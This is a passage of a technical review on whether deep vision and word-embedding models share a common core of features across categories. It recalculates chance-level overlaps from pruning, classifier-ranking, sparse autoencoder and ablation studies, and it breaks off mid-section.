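| Pair | Reported Dice | Chance level (recalculated) |
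|---|---|---|
| Fruits and vegetables | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Animals and fruits | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Transportation and furniture | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Animals and vegetables | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Furniture and vegetables | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Transportation and vegetables | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Animals and transportation | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Fruits and furniture | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Transportation and fruits | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Animals and furniture | 0.15 | 0.19 |

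The correct range for chance is therefore 0.14 to 0.20, not 0.04 to 0.1. The paper does not show how the lower range was calculated. For random sets of these sizes, the Dice coefficient has a standard deviation of about 0.013, so the coefficient for fruits and vegetables is about ten standard deviations above chance, and the coefficients for the last two pairs in the table are about three below. Without fruits and vegetables, the reported coefficients average 0.16, compared with 0.17 expected by chance.

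The small departures from chance may not be random. Every pair of a natural and a man-made category is at or below chance, and every pair within one of these groups is at or above it. Bavaresco and colleagues saw a similar division in the photographs that most strongly activated each set of units. The furniture units responded most to photographs of man-made objects with straight lines and least to photographs of animals or dense vegetation. However, the pattern in the Dice coefficients is weak and comes from ten pairs of five categories.

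A separate problem is that the recurrence counts do not fit the five named categories. A unit in three sets accounts for three places in those sets, so the counts imply 5 + 100 + 516 + 1,426 + 1,622 = 3,669 places in total, but the sizes of the five named sets add up to 3,484. Replacing transportation with the mixed set gives exactly 3,669, and no other choice of five sets does. The Dice coefficients also suggest that the counts include the mixed set instead of transportation. The counts imply a total of 1,389 when the number of units shared by each pair of sets is added up. The reported coefficients imply about 1,398 if the mixed set replaces transportation, but only 1,207 for the five named categories.

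The researchers therefore seem to have left out transportation instead of the mixed set. If anything, this makes their negative result slightly stronger, because the mixed set contains the same kinds of pictures as the other sets and should share more units with them.

The next table compares the reported counts with those expected from random sets of the same sizes. The number of units in no set, 1,563, is 4,096 minus the other counts. The last column also assumes random sets, except that fruits and vegetables share 164 units, as their Dice coefficient implies, instead of the 83 expected by chance.

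| Number of sets | Reported | Random sets | Random, with fruit and vegetable overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 25 | 16 | 23 |
| 3 | 172 | 156 | 172 |
| 2 | 713 | 728 | 714 |
| 1 | 1,622 | 1,675 | 1,625 |
| 0 | 1,563 | 1,519 | 1,560 |

Random sets come close to the reported counts, and the overlap between fruits and vegetables accounts for nearly all of the remaining difference. The pruned sets are not random, since they predict human ratings. But knowing that pruning selected a unit for animals barely helps predict whether it also selected that unit for furniture.

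The conclusion that there is no common core still holds. Only one unit appears in all five sets, which is about what chance would produce. Unreliable selection could hide some core units, but probably not many. If the layer had 50 core units and pruning had a 70% chance of finding each one in each category, about eight would appear in all five sets and another 18 in exactly four, in addition to any other units that appeared there by chance. A core of five or ten units would be much harder to rule out.

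Chance, however, largely explains the group of never-selected units, since random sets of these sizes would also leave out 37% of the layer. A group of units that no category uses would not have been surprising, because *Using deep neural networks for modeling representational spaces* (Truong and Hasson, 2022) found that many units are zero for most pictures, and that removing most of these units does not harm the prediction of human ratings and sometimes helps. But if 500 units were unavailable to every category, random selection from the rest would leave about 1,640 units in no set, more than the 1,563 in the data. A smaller unavailable group is possible, and so is a larger one if categories outside the study would use different units.

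The University of Trento's repository record for Bavaresco and colleagues lists the final version of the paper but no correction or code. A closely related study, *Explaining Human Comparisons Using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps* (Truong, Pesenti and Hasson, 2025), scores features in the same way and has public code. Anyone with the pictures and ratings could therefore repeat the analysis and determine which sets went into the counts.

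### How repeatable the sets are

Overlap near chance could also mean that pruning selects units unreliably. A second experiment by Bavaresco and colleagues provides a reliability ceiling, although they designed it to test their suspicion that people use different properties to compare similar things than to compare dissimilar ones. Someone comparing a gorilla with a zebra may think about general body shape, but may give more weight to the face or fur when comparing the gorilla with another primate.

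For each set of pictures, they divided the 7,140 ratings at the median into high-similarity and low-similarity pairs. They then split each half at random into two groups of 1,785 ratings and pruned the network separately for each of the four groups. They repeated the random split 100 times. The first three rows of the table are average Dice coefficients within one category, and the last two compare each category with the others.

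| | Animals | Transportation | Fruits | Furniture | Mixed set | Vegetables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High and high | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Low and low | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| High and low | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Low, other categories | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| High, other categories | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

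Two feature sets selected from the same kind of rating agree much more closely than sets for different categories, with most coefficients between 0.48 and 0.71. Pruning is therefore reliable enough that it would have revealed a large overlap between animals and furniture if there were one. The main exception is the low-similarity ratings for transportation, at 0.24. The researchers point out that the high-similarity transportation pairs are mostly cars, while the low-similarity pairs range from wheelbarrows to blimps.

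The ceiling is only approximate. Each group has a quarter of the ratings used in the first experiment, so sets based on all the ratings would probably agree better. But all four groups cover the same 120 pictures, so two sets may agree partly because of quirks of those pictures, and sets selected from new animal photographs might agree less. Truong and colleagues found signs of this in their own study, where pruning improved predictions less when the test pictures were new than when only the pairs were new. The paper also gives no set sizes for this experiment, so readers can't calculate the chance level for the coefficients in the table.

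The third row gives a reason to doubt that each category has a single feature set. For animals, the Dice coefficient between high-similarity and low-similarity sets is 0.22, compared with about 0.7 for two sets of the same kind. The units that best predict which animals look very alike are mostly different from those that best predict degrees of difference between dissimilar animals. Pruning with all the ratings at once produces a compromise between these two tasks, and a different mix of pictures could change that compromise. For example, the set for "animals" might have been quite different if all 120 animals had been dogs.

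### Units that do the same job

Pruning scores each unit by removing it while all the others stay in place, so it undervalues units that have a close substitute. Suppose two units both respond to fur, and people care a lot about fur when they compare animals. Removing either unit does little damage because the other still carries the information, so both get low scores. Similarly, if several units in the layer carried a property that mattered for every category, each might rank low every time, and the recurrence counts would not reveal this common core.

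Tarigopula and colleagues tried a procedure that handles this better. It removes the least useful unit, rescores the rest, and repeats. Once one fur unit is gone, the other becomes hard to replace and its score rises. For animals, this procedure kept an average of 408 units instead of 806 and predicted the ratings of new pictures equally well, so about half of the units in the standard set are unnecessary. In the other five sets, it kept between 411 and 518 units, and R² was within 0.03 of the standard method.

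The stepwise procedure is much slower, so the researchers started it from the 1,500 units with the highest scores in the standard ranking. It could therefore miss a unit that this ranking had undervalued. They did not report how much the smaller sets overlap across categories. This comparison would be useful because the chance level for sets of 400 to 500 units is only 0.10 to 0.12, so any real overlap would be easier to see.

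Truong and colleagues provide some evidence that the result does not depend on using the penultimate layer or on the pruning cutoff. They used the same six sets of pictures but scored the 512 feature maps of VGG's last convolutional layer. They removed one map at a time, ran the rest of the network as usual, and measured how the fit to human ratings changed. They then correlated the 512 scores for one category with those for another, including the scores of maps that pruning would discard.

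Most of the correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2, so a map's importance for one category does little to predict its importance for another. Fruits and vegetables were again the exception, with a correlation of 0.67. Truong and colleagues repeated the analysis on a copy of the network trained on Ecoset, a different collection of photographs. The highest correlations there were 0.48 for fruits and vegetables and 0.38 for transportation and furniture. A sizeable core would have raised the correlations for all pairs, because the same maps would score highly for every category.

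All the evidence on overlap in images comes from the VGG family of networks. Bavaresco and colleagues name VGG-19 in their main text and VGG-16 in their appendix. The two differ in depth, but both have 4,096 units in the penultimate layer. Truong and colleagues compared importance scores between categories only in VGG-16. They also tested pruning in several other designs, including one trained without category labels, and it improved predictions for all six sets of pictures in every design. They used the same photographs and ratings as the other two studies, so the three sets of results are far from independent.

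### The same test on words

Before the image study, *Enhancing Interpretability using Human Similarity Judgements to Prune Word Embeddings* applied the method to GloVe, a model that describes each word with 300 features, which are numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. The eight categories were furniture, clothing, birds, vegetables, sports, vehicles, fruit and professions, with 20 to 30 words in each. No feature was in more than six of the eight categories' feature sets. Six features were in six sets, and 220 were in three or fewer.

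The published set sizes range from about 58 to 131 features. If sets of these sizes were chosen at random, about three features would appear in six sets, 0.4 in seven or eight, and 237 in three or fewer. As with images, no feature is common to all categories, as expected by chance. But 80 features appeared in four or more sets, compared with about 63 expected by chance, so the categories share somewhat more features than random sets would.

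The real excess may be larger. The published sizes are averages from tests in which the researchers held back some of the ratings. When pruning uses all the ratings, as it probably did for the recurrence counts, the sets for birds, vegetables, clothing, sports and professions each have about 60 features. This matches the published sizes for birds and vegetables, but the published sizes for the other three are 84 to 102. With those three sets reduced to 60, chance would put only about 40 features in four or more sets. GloVe may therefore have a pool of features that several categories share, even though it has no core.

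Bao and Hasson (2024), in *Identifying and interpreting non-aligned human conceptual representations using language modeling*, pruned the same 300 features using ratings of verbs. The ratings came from 24 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people, and covered seven types of verb, such as verbs of motion and touch. Pruning separately for each type of verb in each group gave 14 sets of features. Of the 300 features, 16 were in seven to nine sets, 19 were in none, and none was in more than nine.

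Random sets of the same sizes would have about six features in seven or more sets and another six in none. Some excess over these numbers is expected, because the 14 sets form seven pairs, and the two sets in each pair cover the same verbs. The overlap within a pair can be very high, with a Dice coefficient of 0.89 for verbs about giving off light, such as "sparkle" and "glow". Comparing the sets in a pair is a stricter test of reliability than splitting one group's ratings, because the two sets come from different people.

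Unlike Bavaresco and colleagues, Bao and Hasson compared each pruned set with a random set of the same size on words held back from pruning. For verbs of touch, the correlation with sighted people's ratings was 0.38 with the pruned set, 0.08 with the random set and 0.14 with all 300 features. But in three of the 14 cases, pruning showed no clear benefit on new words, so those sets may be mostly noise.

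Bao and Hasson's comparison of different verb types has the same problem with chance as the image study. When two feature sets differed in size, they kept only the top-ranked features of the larger set, so that it matched the smaller one in size. The Dice coefficient between verbs of sight and verbs of gaining knowledge, such as "learn" and "discover", was 0.42 in the sighted group and 0.04 in the blind group. They took this as a sign that sighted people associate knowledge more strongly with vision.

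But nearly all of the difference between the groups comes from the sizes of the sets. The smaller set had 126 features in the sighted group and 25 in the blind group. Two random sets of 126 features out of 300 have an expected Dice coefficient of 0.42. For two random sets of 25, it is 0.08, or about two shared features, and the blind group's sets shared one.

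## Features ranked by how strongly they signal a class

Supervised pruning favours features that vary within a category, but a classifier needs features that distinguish the category from everything else. Several research groups have ranked features by how strongly they signal each class, mostly without altering the network, and compared the top-ranked features of different classes. They generally find that related classes share more features than unrelated ones, and none reports a common core. But such a ranking would probably not reveal one, because a feature that raises the scores of all classes equally ranks low for every class.

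### An early test with 20 classes

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, ran this test on AlexNet, a smaller predecessor of VGG. They used its last convolutional layer, which has 256 filters, and kept only the highest value in each filter's map, so every picture became a list of 256 numbers. Each picture showed a single labelled object, cropped to its bounding box, from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection with 20 classes such as bus, cow and sofa.

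For each class, they trained a linear support vector machine, which scores a picture by a weighted sum of its features, as VGG's last layer does. They ranked the filters by the absolute size of their weights and took the top 50 as the set for that class. The overlap between two classes is the number of filters their sets share, divided by 50. Random sets drawn from the 256 filters would have an overlap of 50/256, or 0.195, on average.

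Agrawal and colleagues found little overlap between classes, although related classes were more likely to share filters. A core of moderate size would have been hard to miss. If ten filters were in every class's top 50 and the other 40 were chosen at random, two classes would share 10 + 40 × 40/246 filters on average, or about 16.5, for an overlap of 0.33. The overlap between two random sets has a standard deviation of 0.05, so all 190 pairs would have stood out. A core of two filters would raise the average only to 0.22, which is easy to overlook without averaging over the pairs.

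The cut-off of 50 suits some classes better than others. When the researchers retrained the classifiers on only the top-ranked filters, reaching 90% of full performance took 15 filters for people, 20 for cats, and 100 each for cows and sofas. The set for people therefore probably contains about 35 filters that contribute little. If their order is mostly noise, they pull the measured overlap towards chance. The set for cows leaves out filters that matter.

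### Weights for and against a class

Ranking filters by the size of their weights while ignoring the sign can also count a filter as shared when it supports only one of the two classes. For example, a filter that responds to wheels should get a large positive weight for cars and may get a large negative weight for cats, because a wheel is evidence against a cat. The filter would then be in both sets because both classifiers use it.

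This could explain part of the extra overlap between related classes. The classifier for cats has to reject dogs, which look similar, so a filter for dog snouts might get a large positive weight for dogs and a large negative weight for cats. A filter for fur might get a large positive weight for both. Both filters would count the same way in the overlap figure.

Comparing the weights with their signs avoids the problem. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, did this for a much longer list of concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials and colours. They also used AlexNet. For each concept, they learned one weight per filter, once for segmentation (marking the pixels that belong to the concept) and once for classification (deciding whether the concept appears anywhere in the picture). They then calculated the cosine similarity between the weights of different concepts,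 which is 1 if two concepts weight the filters in the same proportions, about 0 if the weights are unrelated, and −1 if they are exactly opposed.

The concepts most similar to "dog" differed between the two tasks. In segmentation, they were "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73). In classification, they were "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65). "Cat" was not among the five closest in that task, so its similarity to "dog" was at most 0.44.

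A likely reason is that the two tasks contrast dogs with different things. Fong and Vedaldi trained the segmentation weights for dogs only on pictures that contain dogs. Those weights mostly had to separate dogs from backgrounds such as grass and sofas, and a filter for fur or legs does that equally well for dogs and cats. The classification weights also had to reject pictures of cats, so filters common to both animals were less useful. If this is right, the measured overlap between dogs and cats depends heavily on whether the task requires telling them apart or only separating each from the background.

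### How many concepts each filter serves

Fong and Vedaldi also came close to a recurrence count. For each concept, they picked the single filter that did best on its own, then counted the number of concepts for which each filter was best.

The first layer has 64 filters. The segmentation task used pixel labels for 682 concepts, so each first-layer filter was the best one for an average of 10.7 concepts. About 15% of the filters were the best for at least 20 concepts, compared with fewer than 1% if the best filter for each concept were chosen at random. The classification task used 1,189 concepts, an average of 18.6 per filter. About 15% of the filters were the best for at least 30 of them, again compared with fewer than 1% by chance. In the later layers, a few filters were also the best for many concepts, while a substantial portion were not the best for any. One filter in the last convolutional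 layer responded to the torsos of farm animals and was active for sheep, horses and cows.

This unevenness fits a shared pool of filters better than separate filters for each concept. It isn't evidence for or against a shared core, though, because the counts include only the top filter for each concept. A filter that ranked second for all 682 concepts would have a count of zero.

### Depth and similarity between classes

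Filters become more specific to particular classes in deeper layers. Agrawal and colleagues measured this in AlexNet by checking how mixed the classes were when a filter's output was high, with a wider mix meaning a less selective filter. Selectivity rose from the first layer to the seventh, so feature sets for different classes should overlap more in early layers than in late ones, other things being equal.

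Sayyed and Restuccia (2025), in *SINF*, report a similar effect in ResNet50, a deeper network. They averaged each filter's activity over pictures of otters and over pictures of seals, then compared the two patterns. The distance between them was 0.028 in the 40th convolutional layer and 0.111 in the 49th. This comparison covers only one pair of classes and two layers.

They also counted shared filters in VGG16, trained on small photographs from 100 classes. A filter counted as active on a picture if its average output exceeded 70% of its range. They tagged each filter with the 20 classes for which it was active most often and calculated a Jaccard index for pairs of classes in each layer. Dolphins and whales shared more filters than dolphins and tables did.

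The tagging rule gives every filter exactly 20 tags, so every filter has a recurrence count of 20, whether it responds to all 100 classes or only one. The count therefore cannot reveal a common core or class-specific filters. The rule also fixes the average overlap. Twenty tags form 190 of the 4,950 possible pairs of classes, so an average pair shares 3.8% of the filters in any layer, whatever the network has learned. If dolphins and whales share more than that, other pairs must share less. The result can show which pairs share more filters than others, but not how much classes share overall.

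*CHIP* (Cui, Wang and Wang, 2019) compared bullfrogs, tree frogs and zebras in the last convolutional layer of VGG16, which has 512 filters. It measured each filter's importance to each class by switching off random groups of filters many times and fitting a model that predicts the class's score from the filters left on, rather than by using the network's existing weights. Bullfrogs and tree frogs shared more of their ten most important filters than tree frogs and zebras did, which shared few or none.

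Two random sets of ten would share 0.2 filters on average, and would share at least one about 18% of the time. Almost no overlap between tree frogs and zebras is therefore what chance predicts, and it does not show that the network keeps the two classes apart. The fitting method may also lower the overlap, because it uses a penalty that pushes the importance of most filters towards zero. Such a penalty tends to keep only one of two near-identical filters, and not necessarily the same one for both frog classes.

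### Latents chosen by class

Recent work mostly ranks the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of filters. A filter or unit often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers hope that each latent will correspond to just one. If they do, a latent in the sets for both dogs and boats would be better evidence that the two classes share a property than a filter in both sets would be.

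In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 49,152 latents on CLIP, a vision transformer that learned to match pictures with captions. CLIP divides a picture into 196 patches and represents each patch as 768 numbers, which the SAE converts into a small number of active latents. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's embedding with the embeddings of the 1,000 class names and picks the closest.

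The researchers chose latents in three ways. For each class, they counted how many patches in that class's images activated each latent, and kept the latents with the highest counts. They also selected the latents with the highest counts across all classes combined, and chose a third set at random. They then replaced one layer's activity with the SAE's reconstruction, switched off the chosen latents, and measured how often CLIP still named the right class.

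| Latents left on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original network, no SAE | 68.25% |
| All latents | 64.82% |
| No latents | 0.1% |

Removing all latents reduced accuracy to one in a thousand, the rate expected from guessing. Removing only the most frequent latents of a picture's own class also reduced accuracy sharply. Removing the same number of random latents, or of latents that were frequent over the whole dataset, made little difference until the number became large.

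Because latents are selected by frequency, one that is active in nearly every picture could enter every class's set and form part of a common core. If such latents made up most of each set, removing a class's own latents would have had about the same effect as removing the most frequent latents across the dataset. The effects were very different, so each set must contain many latents that matter for that class and are not among the most frequent overall.

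The small effect of removing the dataset-wide latents is harder to interpret. Accuracy doesn't show whether CLIP hardly uses them or whether they raise the scores of all classes by similar amounts, in which case removing them would leave the order of the classes unchanged.

Frequent activity is also a poor guide to how much a classifier relies on a latent. Lim and colleagues compared CLIP with a version that other researchers had adapted to particular sets of pictures by adding a few learned inputs, without changing the original weights. On one set of flower classes, adaptation raised accuracy from 56% to 88% but left the most active latents for each class almost the same. It mainly changed how the model connected the latents to the class names. Two sets of latents chosen by activity can therefore be identical even when the model uses those latents differently.

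### Latents that respond to a branch of WordNet

The number of classes that activate each latent would be a more direct measure of sharing. Lim and colleagues' label entropy comes close to this. For each latent, they calculate the share p of its activity that comes from each class, then sum −p log p over the classes. This is zero if all the activity comes from one class and log m if it is spread evenly over m classes, so its exponential gives an effective number of classes. However, the calculation uses only the pictures that activate the latent most strongly, so a latent that is strongly active for huskies and weakly active for every other class would appear to be specific to huskies.

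A second approach uses WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, are all in this tree. For example, "Pembroke corgi" is under "corgi", which is under "dog". Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, look for latents that respond to all the classes in one branch. They take the classes that activate a latent, find the smallest branch that contains them all, and calculate

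coverage = classes that activate the latent / all ImageNet classes in that branch

One of their latents responds to seven species of bird and has a coverage of 0.119, which implies that the bird branch has 59 classes. A latent that responded to all 59 birds and nothing else would have a coverage of 1.

The network is DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained without category labels. The researchers trained a separate SAE with 12,288 latents on each of its 40 layers, using only the part of the description that represents the whole picture. A longer study, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), compares the latents with the network's own units and with random directions.

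| | Number examined | Coverage above 0.75 | Coverage above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 491,520 | 593 | 479 |
| Random directions | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| Original units | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |

A latent that responds to a single class automatically has a coverage of 1, so a high score is not always a sign of sharing. Layer 36 has 90 latents that respond to more than one class and cover their branch completely, including latents for whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. These are clear cases of sharing between related classes, but they are only 0.7% of the latents in that layer.

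A core latent would also have high coverage. A latent that responded to all 1,000 classes would have a coverage of 1, because the smallest branch containing them is the whole tree. The examples that Olson and colleagues name are all much narrower. In layer 24, most latents respond either to one class or to many dissimilar classes, and the latents that respond to many have low coverage. Dissimilar classes usually share only a very large branch, so low coverage means that the latent responds to only a small part of that branch and is shared by many classes, but not by nearly all of them.

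Coverage depends on the shape of the tree as well as on how many classes share a latent, so a latent for ten whales and a latent for 1,000 assorted objects can have the same score. The number of classes per latent is the numerator of the coverage fraction, so the researchers must have calculated it. Publishing this number for every latent would show how many latents are active in one class, a few classes or nearly all of them. The results would depend on how often a latent must be active in a class for that class to count, so it would be most useful to report them at several thresholds.

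### Dictionary size and training seed

The number of classes per latent depends on the SAE as well as the network. Suppose a network represents wheels the same way for cars, buses and bicycles. A small dictionary may have one latent for wheels, with a recurrence count of three. A larger one may have separate latents for car wheels, bus wheels and bicycle wheels, each with a count of one, so the count no longer reflects the sharing even though the network is the same.

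The random seed also matters. It sets an SAE's initial weights and the order of its training data, and two SAEs that differ only in seed can learn quite different latents. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested how often a latent in one SAE has an equivalent in another. For DINOv2 and SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, Li trained five SAEs per setting and paired each latent with its closest match in each of the others. Li then removed the latent and its match separately and compared how the network's output changed. The two count as equivalent if the difference between these changes is at most half the size of the change from removing the original latent.

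| Network and layer | Latents in the SAE | Equivalent pairs | Latents with an equivalent in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | – |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

When Li shuffled the pairs, none were equivalent, so even a 12% equivalence rate is far above chance. But at layer 6 of DINOv2, 92% of the sampled latents lacked an equivalent in at least one of the other SAEs, so a table of classes per latent for that layer would mostly describe one SAE's dictionary.

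In the last two rows, halving the dictionary raised the share of equivalent pairs from 41% to 70%, which suggests that smaller dictionaries are more repeatable. This is a single comparison, and Li had used the larger of the two dictionaries to develop the test. But a small dictionary may also merge several features into one latent, making classes appear to share more than they do.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (*Beyond SAEs*, 2026) used artificial data, whose true features are known. When the data contained 3,072 features, all equally common, a standard SAE found latents with an average similarity of 0.98 to the true features. With 12,288 features, the similarity fell to 0.37. Recovery was also worse when some features were much rarer than others, as they probably are in real photographs.

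Class counts depend on when a latent is active, and SAEs recover this less well. The correlation between a latent's activity and that of its true feature was only 0.83 with 3,072 features, and it fell to 0.16 with 12,288. An SAE can find a feature for wheels but miss some of the pictures that contain them, which would shorten the list of classes that use the feature.

Agreement between seeds is a useful check because, across the artificial data sets, SAEs that agreed more with each other also came closer to the true features, with a correlation of 0.90 for the features and 0.99 for their activity. Choi and colleagues propose a method that works out the best set of active latents for each input instead of estimating it in one step. On real vision and language models, it improved agreement between seeds by 17.6% for the latents and 35.9% for their activity, compared with the average of six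 kinds of SAE. Anyone who finds a latent that appears in every class's set should check that an equivalent latent also does in SAEs trained with other seeds.

### Features that help every class equally

If a feature has the same weight for every class, setting all of those weights to zero would not change any of the network's answers. This is the main problem with ranking features by how well they separate classes, and better SAEs would not solve it.

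A feature's weight for a class affects the answer only through its difference from the feature's average weight over all classes. The next table shows the weights of four imaginary features. The last two columns count the classes for which each feature is important, meaning that the difference is at least 2. One column ignores the sign of the difference, and the other counts only positive differences.

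| Feature | Dogs | Ducks | Boats | Cars | Ignoring the sign | Positive only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid object | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Living thing | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| Water | −2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| Dog snout | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The solid-object feature is evidence for all four classes but appears in none of their sets. If features are ranked without regard to sign, the features for living things and for water appear in all four sets. They then look like a core, although each is evidence for two classes and against the other two.

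If the sets include only features with positive differences, no feature can appear in every set. Differences from an average add up to zero, so a feature with positive differences for some classes must have negative differences for others. A feature could have a positive difference for nearly all classes, but only if a few large negative differences balanced many small positive ones, and small differences do not rank highly. Because of this arithmetic, such a ranking would show no core in any network.

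Rankings based on activity have the same limit if they compare classes with one another, because no filter can respond more strongly than average to every class. The support vector machines of Agrawal and colleagues differ slightly because each separates one class from the other 19, but a filter that responds equally to all 20 classes still doesn't help to separate any of them, so it should get a small weight in every machine. All the pictures were cut-outs of objects, so a filter that only detected the presence of an object could not help either. Their result counts against a core of filters that help to tell every class from the others, but not against a core of filters that detect objects in general.

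SAEs may hide such a feature in another way. An SAE describes each picture as a fixed starting point plus a sum of active latents, and training penalises latent activity. If a feature is equally present in every picture, the SAE can avoid the penalty by including it in the starting point, where it needs no latent. A count of classes per latent would then omit it.

A feature can also help the network recognise every class indirectly. A filter for edges in an early layer may feed later filters for fur, wheels and windows. Its output alone may be a weak signal of a picture's class, so it ranks low for every class, even though the network could not recognise any of them without it. Finding such a feature requires switching it off and running the later layers without it.

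A feature that detects solid objects in general could rank highly for every class if researchers trained a classifier for each class to separate its objects from patches of empty background instead of from other classes, because the feature would be useful every time. Fong and Vedaldi's segmentation weights are close to this design because they mostly separate a concept from its surroundings. Counting the object classes that give each filter a large positive weight in that task would be a fairer search for a core set of features than any of the rankings by class.

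## Class-specific parts found by intervening on the network

A filter can respond to every picture of a dog and still have no effect on the classification "dog", because later layers may not use its output. Ranking filters by activity can't rule this out, so researchers intervene on the network. They remove, replace or mask part of it, run it again and check which classes it recognizes less accurately. Switching off CLIP's latents was one such test.

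The studies that compare classes mostly find that related classes depend on more of the same parts than unrelated classes do. Several studies also find parts that matter for one class and hardly at all for others. None reports how many parts matter for every class, although the parameter counts in one study imply that its classes share most of their weights.

### Active parts and influential parts

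Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, compared the two directly. The neurons they studied are units in the feed-forward block of each transformer layer, usually 3,072 per layer. For each picture, they build a *neuron path* by choosing one neuron per layer, starting at the first layer and each time adding the neuron that gives the path the highest score. To calculate the score, they raise the chosen neurons together from zero to their normal values in 20 steps and add up how strongly the probability of the correct class responds at each step.

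They then set the whole path to zero and measured the change in accuracy. For comparison, they did the same with the most active neuron in each layer. The table gives the change in percentage points for three standard vision transformers and for MAE-B-16, which first learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures.

| Neurons set to zero | ViT-B-16 | ViT-B-32 | ViT-L-32 | MAE-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
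| Most active in each layer | +0.07 | −0.15 | +0.16 | −2.80 |
| Neuron path | −2.40 | −3.81 | −5.28 | −26.50 |

Both rows remove the same number of neurons. In the three standard models, losing the most active ones made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues found the paths for 50 pictures of each class, counted how often each neuron appeared in them, and calculated the cosine similarity between the counts for different classes. The classes with the most similar counts tended to be related in meaning. Randomly chosen neurons would give a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so even a modest similarity would be well above chance. But the paper gives only examples of the most and least similar classes, without an average for unrelated ones. That average would help show whether all classes share some neurons, because a neuron that appeared in the paths of every class would raise the similarity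 of all pairs.

They also tested whether a class's neurons are enough for recognition. In one test, they kept five neurons per layer, selected for each picture's own class, and set all the other feed-forward neurons to zero. The network still got 54% of answers right, but the choice of neurons may have revealed part of the answer. Keeping the class's most active neurons instead gave 53%, so this test hardly distinguishes neurons that influence recognition from neurons that are merely active.

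### Removing units

In 2020, Bau and colleagues removed units from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. For each kind, they tested how well the network could tell it from all the others, a task where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Units left in the layer | Ski resorts | Average over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | – |
| All except the class's top 20 | 53.5% | 53.0% |
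| Only the class's top 20 | 77.7% | 3.6 points below the full network |

Removing a class's top 20 units tests whether the network needs them to recognize that class, and keeping only those units tests whether they are enough. By these tests, the 20 units are necessary and nearly sufficient for a typical class.

The effect on other classes is evidence against a core. If some units in this layer were vital to every class, they would be among the top 20 for ski resorts, and removing those 20 would harm recognition of all the other scenes. But removing them lowered accuracy across all 365 classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. With only those 20 units left, accuracy was 2.1%, so they are of little use for recognising most other scenes. This evidence is limited because Bau and colleagues give these overall figures only for ski resorts, and because a core unit with a good substitute elsewhere in the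 layer might not reach any class's top 20.

The classes do have to share units in this layer, because with 365 classes and 20 top units for each, the average unit is in the top 20 for about 14 classes. Bau and colleagues also counted the classes for which each unit was among the top four. Units with high counts matched concepts that people can name, such as "airplane" or "tree", better than units that were important to one class or none. Bau and colleagues report that each class depends on a different combination of units. This fits a shared pool in which units for snow and mountains, for example, each help to identify several scenes.

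A later study, *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, silenced the units that responded most strongly to faces in a network trained without category labels. Recognition tended to worsen more for categories that had activated these units more strongly. The correlation was −0.61, so activation accounts for a little over a third of the variation in damage. Silencing face units in the first five layers also sharply reduced the sixth layer's response to faces relative to other categories, so specialised units in later layers depend on those in earlier ones.

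### Faces and objects

The clearest split is between recognising faces and recognising objects. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained networks on both tasks at once and then damaged the filters that mattered most for each. The networks had developed largely separate systems for the two tasks, although nothing in their design required it. Networks trained on only one of the tasks did poorly on the other.

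The split between the two tasks develops with depth. The researchers' index of task segregation rose after the first convolutional layers to a maximum of 0.75, according to a figure caption reproduced by Medical Xpress (2022). MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* describes the early steps as general visual processing and the final ones as dedicated to faces. Any core set of features shared by both tasks should therefore be in the early layers.

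But faces and objects are an extreme comparison. Telling faces apart depends on small differences between images with nearly the same layout, unlike telling a dog from a boat. Two object categories in one classifier may therefore be more likely to share filters. However, Dobs and colleagues also found segregation for other visual categories, to varying degrees.

### Weights that only one class needs

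In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) studied individual weights instead of filters, because two tasks can use the same unit through different weights.

Their method gives every weight in a trained network an on-off switch. Training adjusts the switches but not the weights, and a penalty for each weight left on leads it to switch off weights the network does not need. The final pattern of switches is called a *mask*. They trained one mask on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and ten more masks, each with a different class left out. If a weight mattered only for cats, the mask trained without cats should switch it off. They did not let the masks disconnect the missing class's output, so a drop in accuracy had to come from the earlier layers.

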